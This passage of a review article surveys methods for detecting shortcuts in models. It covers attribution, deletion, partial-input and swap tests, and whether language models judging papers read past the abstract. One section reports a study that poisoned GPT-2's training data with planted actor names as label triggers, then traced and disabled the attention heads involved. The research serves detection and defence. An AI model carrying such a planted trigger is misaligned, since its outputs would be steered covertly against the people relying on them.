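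The theorem concerns the worst case, and the models on which a method fails may not resemble those that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether each method could show which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

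They recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. In one of their examples, with ten features, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect sensitivity over 90% of the time without false alarms. Questions about sections can take far fewer queries, because a title, an abstract and a body can be present or absent in only eight combinations. Some of the resulting papers, however, may be unlike anything the model has seen.

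### Actor names in film reviews

Researchers can also look inside the model for the steps that implement a shortcut. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify two-sentence extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They planted one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative ones. The names appeared in 72 reviews, or 0.3% of the training set.

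Putting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84.1% to 54.3%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 69.9% to 33.4%, an average loss of 33 percentage points. When the names appeared in 1% of the training set, the model misclassified nearly all reviews with a mismatched name. Names that appeared in only 0.1% of the training set and matched the label 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

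To find the parts responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with the planted name and on the same review with a random name. They then repeated the first run, but replaced one component's output with its output from the second run. If this changed the prediction, the name was affecting the prediction through that component. The most important components were a few attention heads (units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights), especially one in the last layer. These "label heads" used information about the name that came mainly from the first layer.

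The researchers tested this pathway by copying its activity from a run with the "negative" actor into a run with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the review contained the actor's name. The pathway therefore explains a little over half of the drop the name causes.

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model makes decisions before it has processed the whole review. Because GPT-2 uses causal attention, what a label head copies from the name can't depend on later words. But the final prediction comes from the last token, which can use the entire review, so later words can still outweigh the early influence of the name, although they often didn't.

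This led to a new method, head-based token attribution, which first selects the heads that push the output strongly towards one label. It then scores each token i by summing A × D over these heads, where A is the attention weight from the last token to token i, and D is how far the information at token i would push the output towards one label if the head copied it. If two tokens each receive half of a head's attention, but D is 4 for one and 0.1 for the other, that head adds 2 to the first token's score and 0.05 to the second's, whereas attention weights alone would make them look equally important.

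On 1,000 positive reviews, head-based attribution separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. LIME ranked the names about as well as head-based attribution, but the gap between its scores for planted and random names was smaller, which makes it harder to choose a cut-off. LIME also needs a thousand or more runs of the model per review, while head-based attribution needs only one. In an ordinary review that ended with the rating "4/10", head-based attribution gave its highest score to "10", the point at which the rating becomes clear.

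Switching off the selected heads reduced the average accuracy drop caused by the planted names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than a point. Compared with the original names, the "negative" actor now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, but the "positive" actor still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points.

The experiment is good evidence of how GPT-2 handles this shortcut, but it doesn't show that larger models handle abstracts the same way. When the planted names were rarer, more components were involved, and the most important head no longer distinguished the planted names from random ones. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that a model may gather the meaning of a whole sentence at its final full stop, which would then receive a misleadingly high score. This problem is worse in long papers because, in a model like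 GPT-2, a token in the introduction can contain information from the abstract. Head-based attribution might then wrongly attribute that information to the body.

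## What do removing, isolating and swapping sections show?

Instead of scoring each word's influence, researchers can change which sections a model receives and measure how its predictions change. For a section such as the abstract, there are four common tests:

| Test | What researchers do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion at test time | Take a model trained on whole papers and remove the abstracts from the test papers | How much worse does this model do when abstracts are suddenly missing? |
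| Deletion and retraining | Remove the abstracts from every paper and train a new model | How well can a model do the task without abstracts? |
| Partial-input baseline | Train and test a new model on abstracts alone | How well do abstracts predict the label by themselves? |
| Counterfactual swap | Take a model trained on whole papers and give each test paper another paper's abstract | Do this model's predictions depend on which abstract it receives? |

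Only test-time deletion and swapping examine the original model, so only they can measure its reliance on a section.

### Why deletion at test time is hard to interpret

If accuracy falls after a section is deleted, the reason may only be that the model handles incomplete inputs badly, as with the photographs described earlier that had 90% of their pixels replaced.

Hooker and colleagues also tested deletion on artificial data with 16 features. Only four contained information about the label, but all 16 contained the same random noise. When they deleted the 12 uninformative features first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while newly trained models lost no accuracy until they began to delete the four informative features. The original model had probably used the 12 uninformative features as suppressor variables, to subtract the noise, so its loss of accuracy was not evidence that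 those features contained information about the label.

Deletion can also push a model towards one answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out other parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Researchers call this skew missingness bias. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often the model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with random gaps. If a model labels 50% of intact scans healthy but 90% of scans with gaps, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence is zero if the proportions stay the same, although the model could still be making more mistakes that balance out.

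Known remedies include filling the gaps with realistic content and retraining the model on inputs with gaps. Sridhar and colleagues propose a method that takes less computation. They leave the model unchanged and train a linear correction to its outputs, so that predictions on inputs with gaps match those on intact inputs. This often worked as well as retraining or better. It would be risky for measuring reliance on abstracts, though, because a correction trained on papers without abstracts would learn to undo the change that researchers want to measure.

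Models that write their answers may also stop answering when part of the input is removed. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, removed the pictures from 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. The share of responses with no readable choice rose from 10.3% to 67.5% for gpt-5-nano, but only from 0% to 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. A comparison of the two models' drops in accuracy would therefore partly reflect how often each one guesses when the picture is missing.

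All these problems make a section look more important than it is, but test-time deletion can also hide a shortcut. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset of premise-hypothesis pairs. With the premises removed, the models scored between 35.2% and 35.5% on the main test set, about the same as always giving the most common label. The paper treats this as a sign that the models did not exploit cues in the hypotheses. But a model that has never seen an example without a premise might give nearly the same label every time, even if it relies on those cues when the premise is present. RoBERTa looked worse on the same dataset when premises were swapped, as described below.

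### Unique and shared contributions

Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it can make every section look unimportant if the sections repeat one another. In a hypothetical example, a citation model explains 55% of the variance in citation rates when trained on abstracts alone, 60% when trained on bodies alone, and 62% when trained on both.

A section's unique share is how much the model's score drops without it. The shared part is what either section could supply, which here is 0.55 + 0.60 − 0.62 = 0.53. The Shapley value averages what a section adds on its own and what it adds when the other section is already there.

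| | Abstract | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the section alone | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Unique share | 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02 | 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07 |
| Shapley value | (0.55 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.285 | (0.60 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.335 |

Abstracts share most of their usable information with the rest of the input, so a model retrained without them loses little accuracy, and a model trained only on them does nearly as well as one trained on everything. Running only the deletion experiment would therefore suggest that abstracts contribute almost nothing, even though they contain nearly everything a model can use.

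The two Shapley values add up to 0.62 because each section gets its unique share plus half of the shared part. This equal split is a convention. Equally accurate models can take the shared information from different sections, and only a test on the trained model itself, such as a swap, can show which section it uses.

If ForeCite's ablation involved retraining, it estimates only the abstract's unique share, and that estimate is small enough that it could be partly due to chance. Measuring every share requires a separate model for each combination of sections, which means three models for two sections, seven for three, and 1,023 for ten.

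### Hypotheses without premises

Partial-input baselines became well known in 2018, when two groups applied them to natural language inference. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI, both collections of sentence pairs. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35% on either.

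The clues came from how people wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, crowdworkers saw a photo's caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true (labelled "neutral") and one that was definitely false. They often wrote false sentences by using "nobody" or "no", or by describing someone as sleeping. They often wrote true ones by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral sentences often added a purpose or cause and tended to be longer, so that half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because their example of a true sentence was about "animals outdoors", and both words became clues.

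Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a network that saw only the hypotheses, without the premises. It beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. On one dataset, whose sentences came from automatic templates, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result with premises was 80.6%.

Poliak and colleagues point out that a model that succeeds without the premise might be using general knowledge, which could be a legitimate part of understanding language. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, also allows for legitimate success on partial inputs. It has language models answer from the choices alone and guess the missing question. It counts a correct answer as evidence of a shortcut only if the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one.

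### A working cue may go unused

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but a model trained on the whole input may not use it. Gururangan and colleagues thought that existing models relied heavily on such cues. They split the test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" examples, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part.

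This gap is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that gave the same answers as the hypothesis-only classifier would score zero on the hard examples, so the full-input model's 72.7% suggests that it got a lot of information from the premises. The hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to cues, such as unusual wording.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested this more directly with the edited premises mentioned earlier. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, and rewrote the context by hand so that the right answer changed. For example, one hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise had her walking an ox in a green field, and the new one had her riding it in the Sahara. There were 600 such examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task.

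On the SNLI half, RoBERTa was right 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time when the correct label changed from neutral to entailment. Each figure comes from 50 examples, so it is imprecise, but the gap is large enough to suggest that cues in the hypothesis still override the premise in some cases.

### Cues that no single part contains

A baseline that fails is no guarantee of a clean dataset either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding a meaningless code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Together, the two words determined the label:

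| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so the code word in A or B alone gives a model no information about the answer. A model that sees both can get every example right without understanding either sentence. If researchers kept only the code words, neither part would explain anything alone, but together they would explain everything. Each part's unique share would be 1 and the shared part would be −1, where a negative value means that the information lies in the combination.

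Real data contain weaker cues of this kind. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, which corresponds to about 15% of the examples that the first classifier had got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was that a boy was crying, and the noun was "camera". The classifier correctly chose "contradiction", and similar training examples showed children smiling at a camera. Feng and colleagues consider this an artifact because a person would find the single word useless. It might also be reasonable background knowledge, but in either case the classifier didn't need the rest of the premise.

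In SWAG, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a text, the wrong answers were chosen to fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, given the full input, then solved the test easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that using baselines to filter a dataset in this way can make it just difficult enough to fool those baselines.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception for multimodal language models, uses a similar filter. It checks each question without the image, then removes or rewrites the question if the wording or common assumptions reveal the answer, so that ignoring the image can't explain a high score. The filter helps, but it can miss text cues, and it isn't designed to catch cues in the image, such as a visible label that gives away the answer.

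### Swapping one part for another

A swap tests the original model without leaving a gap in the input. Elazar and colleagues turned this into a standard procedure, the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test:

1. Run the trained model on ordinary pairs, and keep those for which it predicts some relation between the two parts, such as entailment or contradiction.
2. Replace one part, such as the premise, with the same part of a randomly chosen example.
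3. Measure how often the prediction changes. This share is the model's attentiveness to the replaced part.

Two unrelated sentences should almost always be labelled neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer when the premise is swapped for an unrelated one. Other tasks have their own default, such as "not a paraphrase" or "no answer in this passage". The test excludes pairs for which the model already predicts the default, because the right answer would usually stay the same after a swap. Elazar and colleagues repeated each swap with five random replacements.

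They also checked 50 swapped examples by hand for each of ten datasets. The expected change was right for every example in six datasets, and for 92% to 98% in the other four. They left out SNLI because "neutral" was correct in only 70% of its swapped pairs. Its captions describe a small range of scenes, and readers tend to assume that "a man" in one sentence is "the person" in the other, so two random captions often contradict each other.

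These are the results for seven of the datasets, with models fine-tuned on each. The middle columns compare always predicting the most common label with the best model trained on one part of the input.

| Dataset and task | Most common label (%) | Best partial-input model (%) | Attentiveness of full-input models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, inference | 52.7 | 63.2 | 97.0–100 |
| WANLI, inference | 48.3 | 55.7 | 97.8–99.8 |
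| MNLI, inference | 35.4 | 61.7 | 46.9–81.8 |
| QQP, paraphrase | 63.2 | 78.8 | 97.1–99.9 |
| PAWS, paraphrase | 55.8 | 58.6 | 78.7–100 |
| SQuAD2.0, reading comprehension | 33.4 | 98.5 | 97.6–99.5 |
| NewsQA, reading comprehension | 28.8 | 96.8 | 98.9–99.7 |

MNLI hypotheses contain strong cues, and the models often kept their answer when the premise changed. RoBERTa-base, for example, kept it in about 27% of cases, although the deletion test had found no sign that RoBERTa used the hypothesis alone. The lowest attentiveness score, 46.9%, came from a model with only 60.9% accuracy on the task, but no model scored above 82%. In five of the six model families, the larger version was more accurate than the smaller one but had a lower attentiveness score.

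A strong cue did not always have this effect. On QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora, one question was enough for 78.8% accuracy, yet nearly all the full-input models changed their answer after almost every swap. On PAWS, a single sentence was almost useless, so RoBERTa-large can't have been using a strong cue in one sentence when it kept its answer in 21% of swaps. Two random sentences may look unlike anything in PAWS, whose pairs come from scrambling words, so a swap can create unfamiliar input too.

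The reading-comprehension models were highly attentive, although the partial-input models had scored higher than ordinary ones. DeBERTa-large reached 98.5% on SQuAD2.0 in the question-only baseline, against 89.6% with the proper passage. For this baseline, Elazar and colleagues replaced the passage with a random one and inserted the right answer somewhere in it. A model could then do well by picking out the phrase that didn't belong, which would not help with an ordinary passage. Part of the mismatch therefore probably comes from the baseline's design, but the result is still a good reason not to infer reliance from a baseline.

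On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures, swapping the images changed the BLIP model's answer in 65.1% of cases, and swapping the questions changed it in 89.6%. The paper describes this as greater attention to images, but under its own definition the scores indicate greater attention to questions.

### GPT-3 and the number of examples

Elazar and colleagues also tested models that learned the task from demonstrations in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. GPT-3's attentiveness to the premise on MNLI fell as they added demonstrations, while its accuracy rose:

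| Demonstrations in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7 | 92.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| 6 | 76.3 | 62.5 |
| 9 | 77.4 | 62.0 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the demonstrations helped. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MNLI examples during pretraining, which would give it high accuracy on the originals and poor results on new combinations. But memorisation doesn't obviously explain why attentiveness was so high without demonstrations. Alternatively, GPT-3 may have answered "neutral" too readily before it saw demonstrations. That would lower its accuracy but raise its attentiveness, since "neutral" is the expected answer after a swap.

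Prompted models don't always show this decline. Flan-T5-XL, which had been fine-tuned with instructions on more than 1,800 tasks, scored 98.9% for attentiveness without demonstrations and 98.6% with three. Its accuracy was about 89% in both cases.

### What swaps miss

A model can be highly attentive to part of its input without understanding it. Elazar and colleagues note that a model could score almost perfectly on this measure by checking whether the two sentences share words, because randomly paired sentences rarely do. That model would fail on a pair like "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

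The test also leaves out all examples the model originally labeled neutral, so it can't detect inattention on them. Its results are meaningless for a model that always gives the same label. Elazar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting attentiveness alongside accuracy.

Swapping sections between whole papers raises further difficulties. A citation forecast has no neutral label, and two random abstracts may come from papers with similar citation rates, so swapping them could barely change the forecast even if the model used only the abstract. Researchers would have to choose abstracts from papers with very different rates and see whether the forecast moved towards the donor's rate. They could then swap the bodies and compare. A diabetes paper with an asthma abstract is also a strange input, so reversing a trial's result within an otherwise unchanged paper can be a cleaner test.

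### Audits of questions about images

Researchers have recently used these tests to check benchmarks for multimodal models. Degtiarev and colleagues examined three models on questions from MMStar, whose makers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. On 303 of the 1,500 questions (20.2%), the models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image.

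Some ties arise by chance. To estimate how many, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the no-image results among the questions, keeping each model's overall accuracy the same, and got ties on 17.0%. The actual rate was only 3.2 percentage points higher. The gap was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), where background knowledge could plausibly replace the picture. All three models answered correctly without the image on only 26 of the 303 tied questions, and on 164 all three were wrong both with and without it. MMStar's filter seems to have worked fairly well, at least against cues in the text. But missing answers from gpt-5-nano may have hidden some questions that it could have answered without the image.

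Models can often answer medical questions without the accompanying images. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model configurations on multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets. Average accuracy was 62.63% with the full input, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options. Wang and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that models never use the images, since the image and the text can each supply the same answer.

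They then tested individual cues. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, so they edited the options to reduce the difference while keeping the same correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.87 points less often, so the errors shifted towards the edited options. This is better evidence of reliance on these cues than the baseline is, although lengthening a wrong option may also have made it more medically plausible.

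Wang and colleagues then selected 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. Without images, the models answered 5.21% of them correctly, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This suggests that the selection removed questions the models had answered by luck as well as those with cues, and that other models might do better. Wang and colleagues call the set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts.

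*DecisionPivot* (2026), which tests models that make decisions within larger AI systems, includes partial-input checks of its own questions. In one task, the model judges whether a call to a software tool is valid. Checking only the schema, which specifies the form a call must take, gives 91.7% accuracy. Whether this is a shortcut depends on the purpose of the task. A person would check the schema too, but a high score is weak evidence that a model can judge the rest of the situation.

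### Finding the step where an agent failed

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), the most thorough recent audit, combines several of the tests. It examines three benchmarks in which a language model, called the judge, reads the log of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and identifies the step or agent responsible. This should require comparing steps. For example, an agent's claim that it is ready to put a book away is an error only if an earlier step shows that it never found the book.

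The benchmark Who&When Pro contains failures created by inserting an error into an agent's run. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately and picked the highest-scoring one. On 311 runs of a text-game agent, it found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1, reading the whole log, found it in 58.8% of runs. The logs omit the agent's reasoning after the inserted error, so an even simpler rule, picking the last step with any reasoning, finds the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs.

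To see whether judges used this second cue, Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with new text related to the task. This moved the last step with reasoning to the end of the run without moving the error. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0. Deleting the reasoning lowered their accuracy by more than 40 points, so these judges did use it, but they didn't depend much on where it stopped.

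Two versions each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, trained as judges on the benchmark's own labels, scored at least 99.7% on the original logs. With the added reasoning, the smaller model's scores fell by 97.7 and 99.0 points, and the larger model's by 35.7 and 30.9. Before this training, the same text had lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 4.5 points.

When the judges answered wrongly, they rarely chose the step the cue now pointed to. At most 8.4% of a trained judge's earlier answers moved to the new last step with reasoning, and the errors were spread across various steps after the true one. The loss of accuracy made the judges' dependence on the cue obvious, but counting only how often they followed the cue would have missed most of it.

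The classifier's perfect score is harder to interpret. Xu and Gao acknowledge that the mistake may be clear enough for a careful reader to spot from the faulty step alone, or that the step may contain traces of how the error was inserted. Their tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

Overall accuracy was also misleading on a second benchmark, AFTraj, which mixes inserted errors with natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the current step each found 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 were the same. The classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. They tied only because about two thirds of the failures in the test set were inserted. GPT-4.1 found 56.8% of the 81 failures that the classifier missed, so it detected many errors that the words of a single step did not reveal.

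## Do language models read past the abstract when they judge papers?

Xu and Gao's trained judges depended heavily on a cue, while GPT-4.1, which they only prompted, depended on it much less. Models that judge papers can differ in a similar way. ForeCite was trained on papers with known citation rates, so it could learn which features of abstracts predict those rates. A general-purpose model such as ChatGPT instead receives a paper and a description of a scoring scale, then writes a report and a score. Its developers may have trained it on many papers and reviews, but researchers who use it this way don't train it on their own ratings.

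A shortcut has to be defined differently here because the task has no training set, so nobody can show that a cue worked there and fails elsewhere. The nearest equivalent is a way of scoring that agrees with experts on ordinary papers but goes wrong when an abstract overstates what the research achieved. Researchers can't retrain a commercial model without the abstracts, so they vary the prompt instead. The paper may also have been in the model's pretraining data, in which case the model could draw on information that isn't in the input.

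### Scores from abstracts and from full papers

Most of the comparisons use the scale of the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment that rates research from 1* to 4* for originality, significance and rigour. In *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models*, Thelwall (2024) gave the REF instructions to three versions of ChatGPT and asked for scores for 51 information science articles. Each model scored each article 30 times, and the scores were averaged because they vary between runs. The full texts left out tables, figures and references.

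Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes*, used the same averaging on manuscripts as first submitted, with each venue's own instructions to reviewers. These are the Spearman correlations with human ratings in the two studies:

| Papers | Model | Title and abstract | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 information science articles | GPT-3.5 | 0.674 | 0.625 |
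| The same 51 articles | GPT-4o mini | 0.571 | 0.506 |
| The same 51 articles | GPT-4o | 0.678 | 0.675 |
| 250 submissions to ICLR 2017 | GPT-4o mini | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 250 submissions to F1000Research | GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.09 |

On the 51 articles, the abstract did as well as the full text or slightly better. When GPT-3.5 saw only titles, its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings. But Thelwall wrote all 51 articles and was the only human rater.

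Full text helped with the conference submissions, but an earlier test by Zhou and colleagues, which Thelwall and Yaghi cite, found the opposite for the same conference. GPT-3.5's correlation fell from 0.282 with abstracts to 0.091 with full papers. The two tests used different models and prompts, so the value of the full text evidently depends on more than the papers.

The F1000Research result shows how a rating scale can hide what a model has extracted from a paper. Reviewers on this open-review publishing platform choose between approval, approval with reservations and rejection. Even with full texts, GPT-4o mini's average was exactly the middle option for 244 of the 250 papers, so its scores varied too little to correlate meaningfully with anything. At SciPost Physics, a journal whose reviewers rate four qualities separately, correlations from abstracts ranged from 0.08 for clarity to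 0.25 for validity and originality. Thelwall and Yaghi found usable full texts for only 104 of the 250 SciPost papers, and using these raised some correlations and lowered others.

Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, improved on the 51-article study by using ratings from other people. Their 58 articles came from the information school at the University of Sheffield, where two colleagues had reviewed each article and a senior team had agreed the final rating. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on abstracts and on several versions of the full text. All correlations with the departmental ratings were positive, and all but one were significantly above zero. The correlations were moderate for the two GPT models, whether they were given abstracts or full text, and weaker for Gemini.

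No version of the input was consistently best, but 58 articles are too few to detect a modest advantage for one of them. The problem at F1000Research also affected Gemini's results here. When Gemini received complete PDFs, it gave a 3 in 95.2% of its individual scores.

Tests of newer models often use abstracts alone. Thelwall (2026), in *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality*, extended the method across all of science and included ChatGPT-5 mini. The study compared scores based on titles and abstracts with the average quality of each department's work. It adds to the evidence that abstracts predict quality, but it can't show what a model would gain from reading the rest of the paper.

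### Full text raises scores

*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) found that two models scored articles higher on average when given the full text instead of only the title and abstract. A model that ignored the body of a paper would give about the same score with or without it. The models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, both have downloadable weights. They scored 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals, and each article's score was an average of five runs for each input. With full text, GPT-OSS-120B's average rose from 2.456 to 2.605 and Gemma's from 2.690 to 2.944.

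The increase varied by topic. GPT-OSS-120B scored machine-learning research relatively higher when it had only abstracts, and food-quality research relatively higher when it had full texts. Gemma scored randomised trials relatively higher from abstracts and soil research relatively higher from full texts. The word "patients" appeared in the titles or abstracts of 31.9% of the articles whose Gemma scores gained least from full text, compared with 22.2% of those whose scores gained most.

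Thelwall considers whether complex research gains from full text because an abstract is too short to describe it adequately. This fits poorly, because machine learning is complex and gained little. The opposite pattern would also need explaining. The study has no expert ratings to show which set of scores is more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B's average scores for the 15 journals were almost perfectly correlated between the two inputs (r = 0.99), so full text changed the standing of certain topics but changed the order of the journals little.

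Higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate. On Thelwall's own 51 articles, full text raised GPT-4o's average from 2.99 to 3.16, further from the human average of 2.75, and left the correlation unchanged. In the Sheffield study, full text raised GPT-4o's scores even for the three articles that departmental colleagues had rated lowest, from averages between 2.93 and 3.00 on the abstracts to averages between 3.03 and 3.17.

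### Are scores from abstracts only guesses?

Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models' ability to score papers is "a guess rather than an evaluation", because they can do it from the title and abstract alone. This is a reasonable description of scores based on abstracts, which rarely contain enough detail to judge whether a study was rigorous. A model that scores rigour from an abstract therefore has to go beyond the evidence. In an extreme case that Thelwall found while testing prompts, GPT-4o was given the fragment "An experiment to ...", invented the rest of the title and rated the imaginary article 3*.

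Scores from full papers aren't necessarily guesses just because scores from abstracts are. The abstract test works like a partial-input baseline, so it can't show what a model does with the whole paper. The only difference from such a baseline is that the same network scores both the abstracts and the full papers, but a network can use different evidence when it receives different text.

If a model scores papers equally accurately from abstracts and full texts, that is very weak evidence that it used the same information both times. GPT-4o's scores for the 51 articles correlated with Thelwall's ratings at 0.678 from abstracts and 0.675 from full texts. Two sets of scores with those correlations could correlate with each other at anything from −0.08, which is practically no correlation, to almost exactly 1.

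The actual correlation between the two sets was 0.858, and this is more informative. Both sets partly follow Thelwall's ratings, which would make them resemble each other to some extent. The standard formula for removing that influence gives a partial correlation:

(0.858 − 0.678 × 0.675) / √((1 − 0.678²)(1 − 0.675²)) ≈ 0.74

GPT-4o's scores from abstracts and from full texts differed from Thelwall's in mostly the same ways. If it rated an article too generously from the abstract, it usually did so from the full text as well. This suggests that much of both scores was based on the same information, but not necessarily information from the abstract. Other sections repeat much of the abstract, and a preference for certain topics would affect both scores equally.

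The Sheffield study provides direct evidence that GPT-4o judged articles differently when it had the full text rather than only the abstract, but with similar accuracy. Two of the researchers compared human and model reports on 15 of the articles. When GPT-4o had only an abstract, it sometimes criticised the article for leaving out information that was in the full text. One report asked for details of the sample, the participants and the coding of the data, all of which the article provided. Reports on full texts didn't contain this kind of mistake, so the model must have used the body to some extent, but its scores agreed with the department's about as well as they did when it had only abstracts.

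This mistake could also partly explain why abstract-only scores are lower. The model may be treating missing text as missing work, which is a form of missingness bias, rather than finding less merit in the research.

Noise in the human ratings could also hide a benefit from reading more. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If two sets of expert ratings correlated at only 0.5 and their errors were independent, even a perfect measure of quality would correlate with either set at only √0.5, or about 0.71. A model could therefore learn a lot about a paper's rigour from its methods section without its scores matching the human ratings much better.

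### Novelty claims and other wording

Models may also score papers on what their authors claim, without checking whether the research supports it. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024) found that ChatGPT's scores from abstracts had some value in every field except clinical medicine, but argued that it was probably relying on the abstracts' claims, since it had no access to the research behind them.

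*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* examined 99,245 journal articles from the 2021 REF. The researchers compiled 282 three-word phrases that announce something new, such as "the first attempt" or "study provides new". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one, and ChatGPT scored these abstracts higher on average in all four of the REF's broad subject groups, by 0.080 to 0.106 points on the four-point scale.

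The difference was mostly in originality. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality, 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour. The originality gap was the largest of the three in 30 of the 34 REF subject areas. This suggests that the scores are related to novelty in particular, because significance and rigour might also rise if novelty phrases just occurred in better papers or in longer, more polished abstracts.

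The link between these phrases and higher scores can't show whether the model responds to the phrases or to the novelty itself. Authors who have found something new are more likely to say so, and a model that recognised original research from its description would produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that the phrases caused the higher scores.

They also found that ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases higher than a REF-based ranking did in 33 of the 34 subject areas, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. But the REF had deleted its scores for individual articles, so the researchers had to give each article its department's average. ChatGPT would therefore appear to overrate an unusually original paper from an average department, even if the assessors had given that paper the top score.

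Experiments that change the wording avoid this problem. In several, including Kaneko's, rewording only the abstract raised models' ratings of full papers. The body stayed the same, so these models relied on the abstract to some degree even when they had the rest of the paper. The results don't show that they relied on it exclusively, and most of the papers came from machine learning and related fields. Other superficial features can also affect ratings. The same article describes an experiment in which GPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower scores when they carried the names of less prestigious institutions.

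Relying on abstracts is a problem partly because they are not always faithful summaries. An analysis of eight journals, cited in the novelty study, found that authors in the sciences generally expressed their claims more confidently in abstracts than in discussion sections. A model that follows the abstract may treat the claims as too certain and miss their qualifications.

In the worst cases, the abstract gives no sign that anything is wrong. *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, in The Scientist, reports that Thelwall and colleagues gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 217 retracted or disputed articles 30 times each, and it did not flag the problems. A careful person with only the abstract would probably miss many of them too. But information about the retractions was public, so the failure suggests that the model's general knowledge is a poor safeguard.

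### Cancer trials with reversed results

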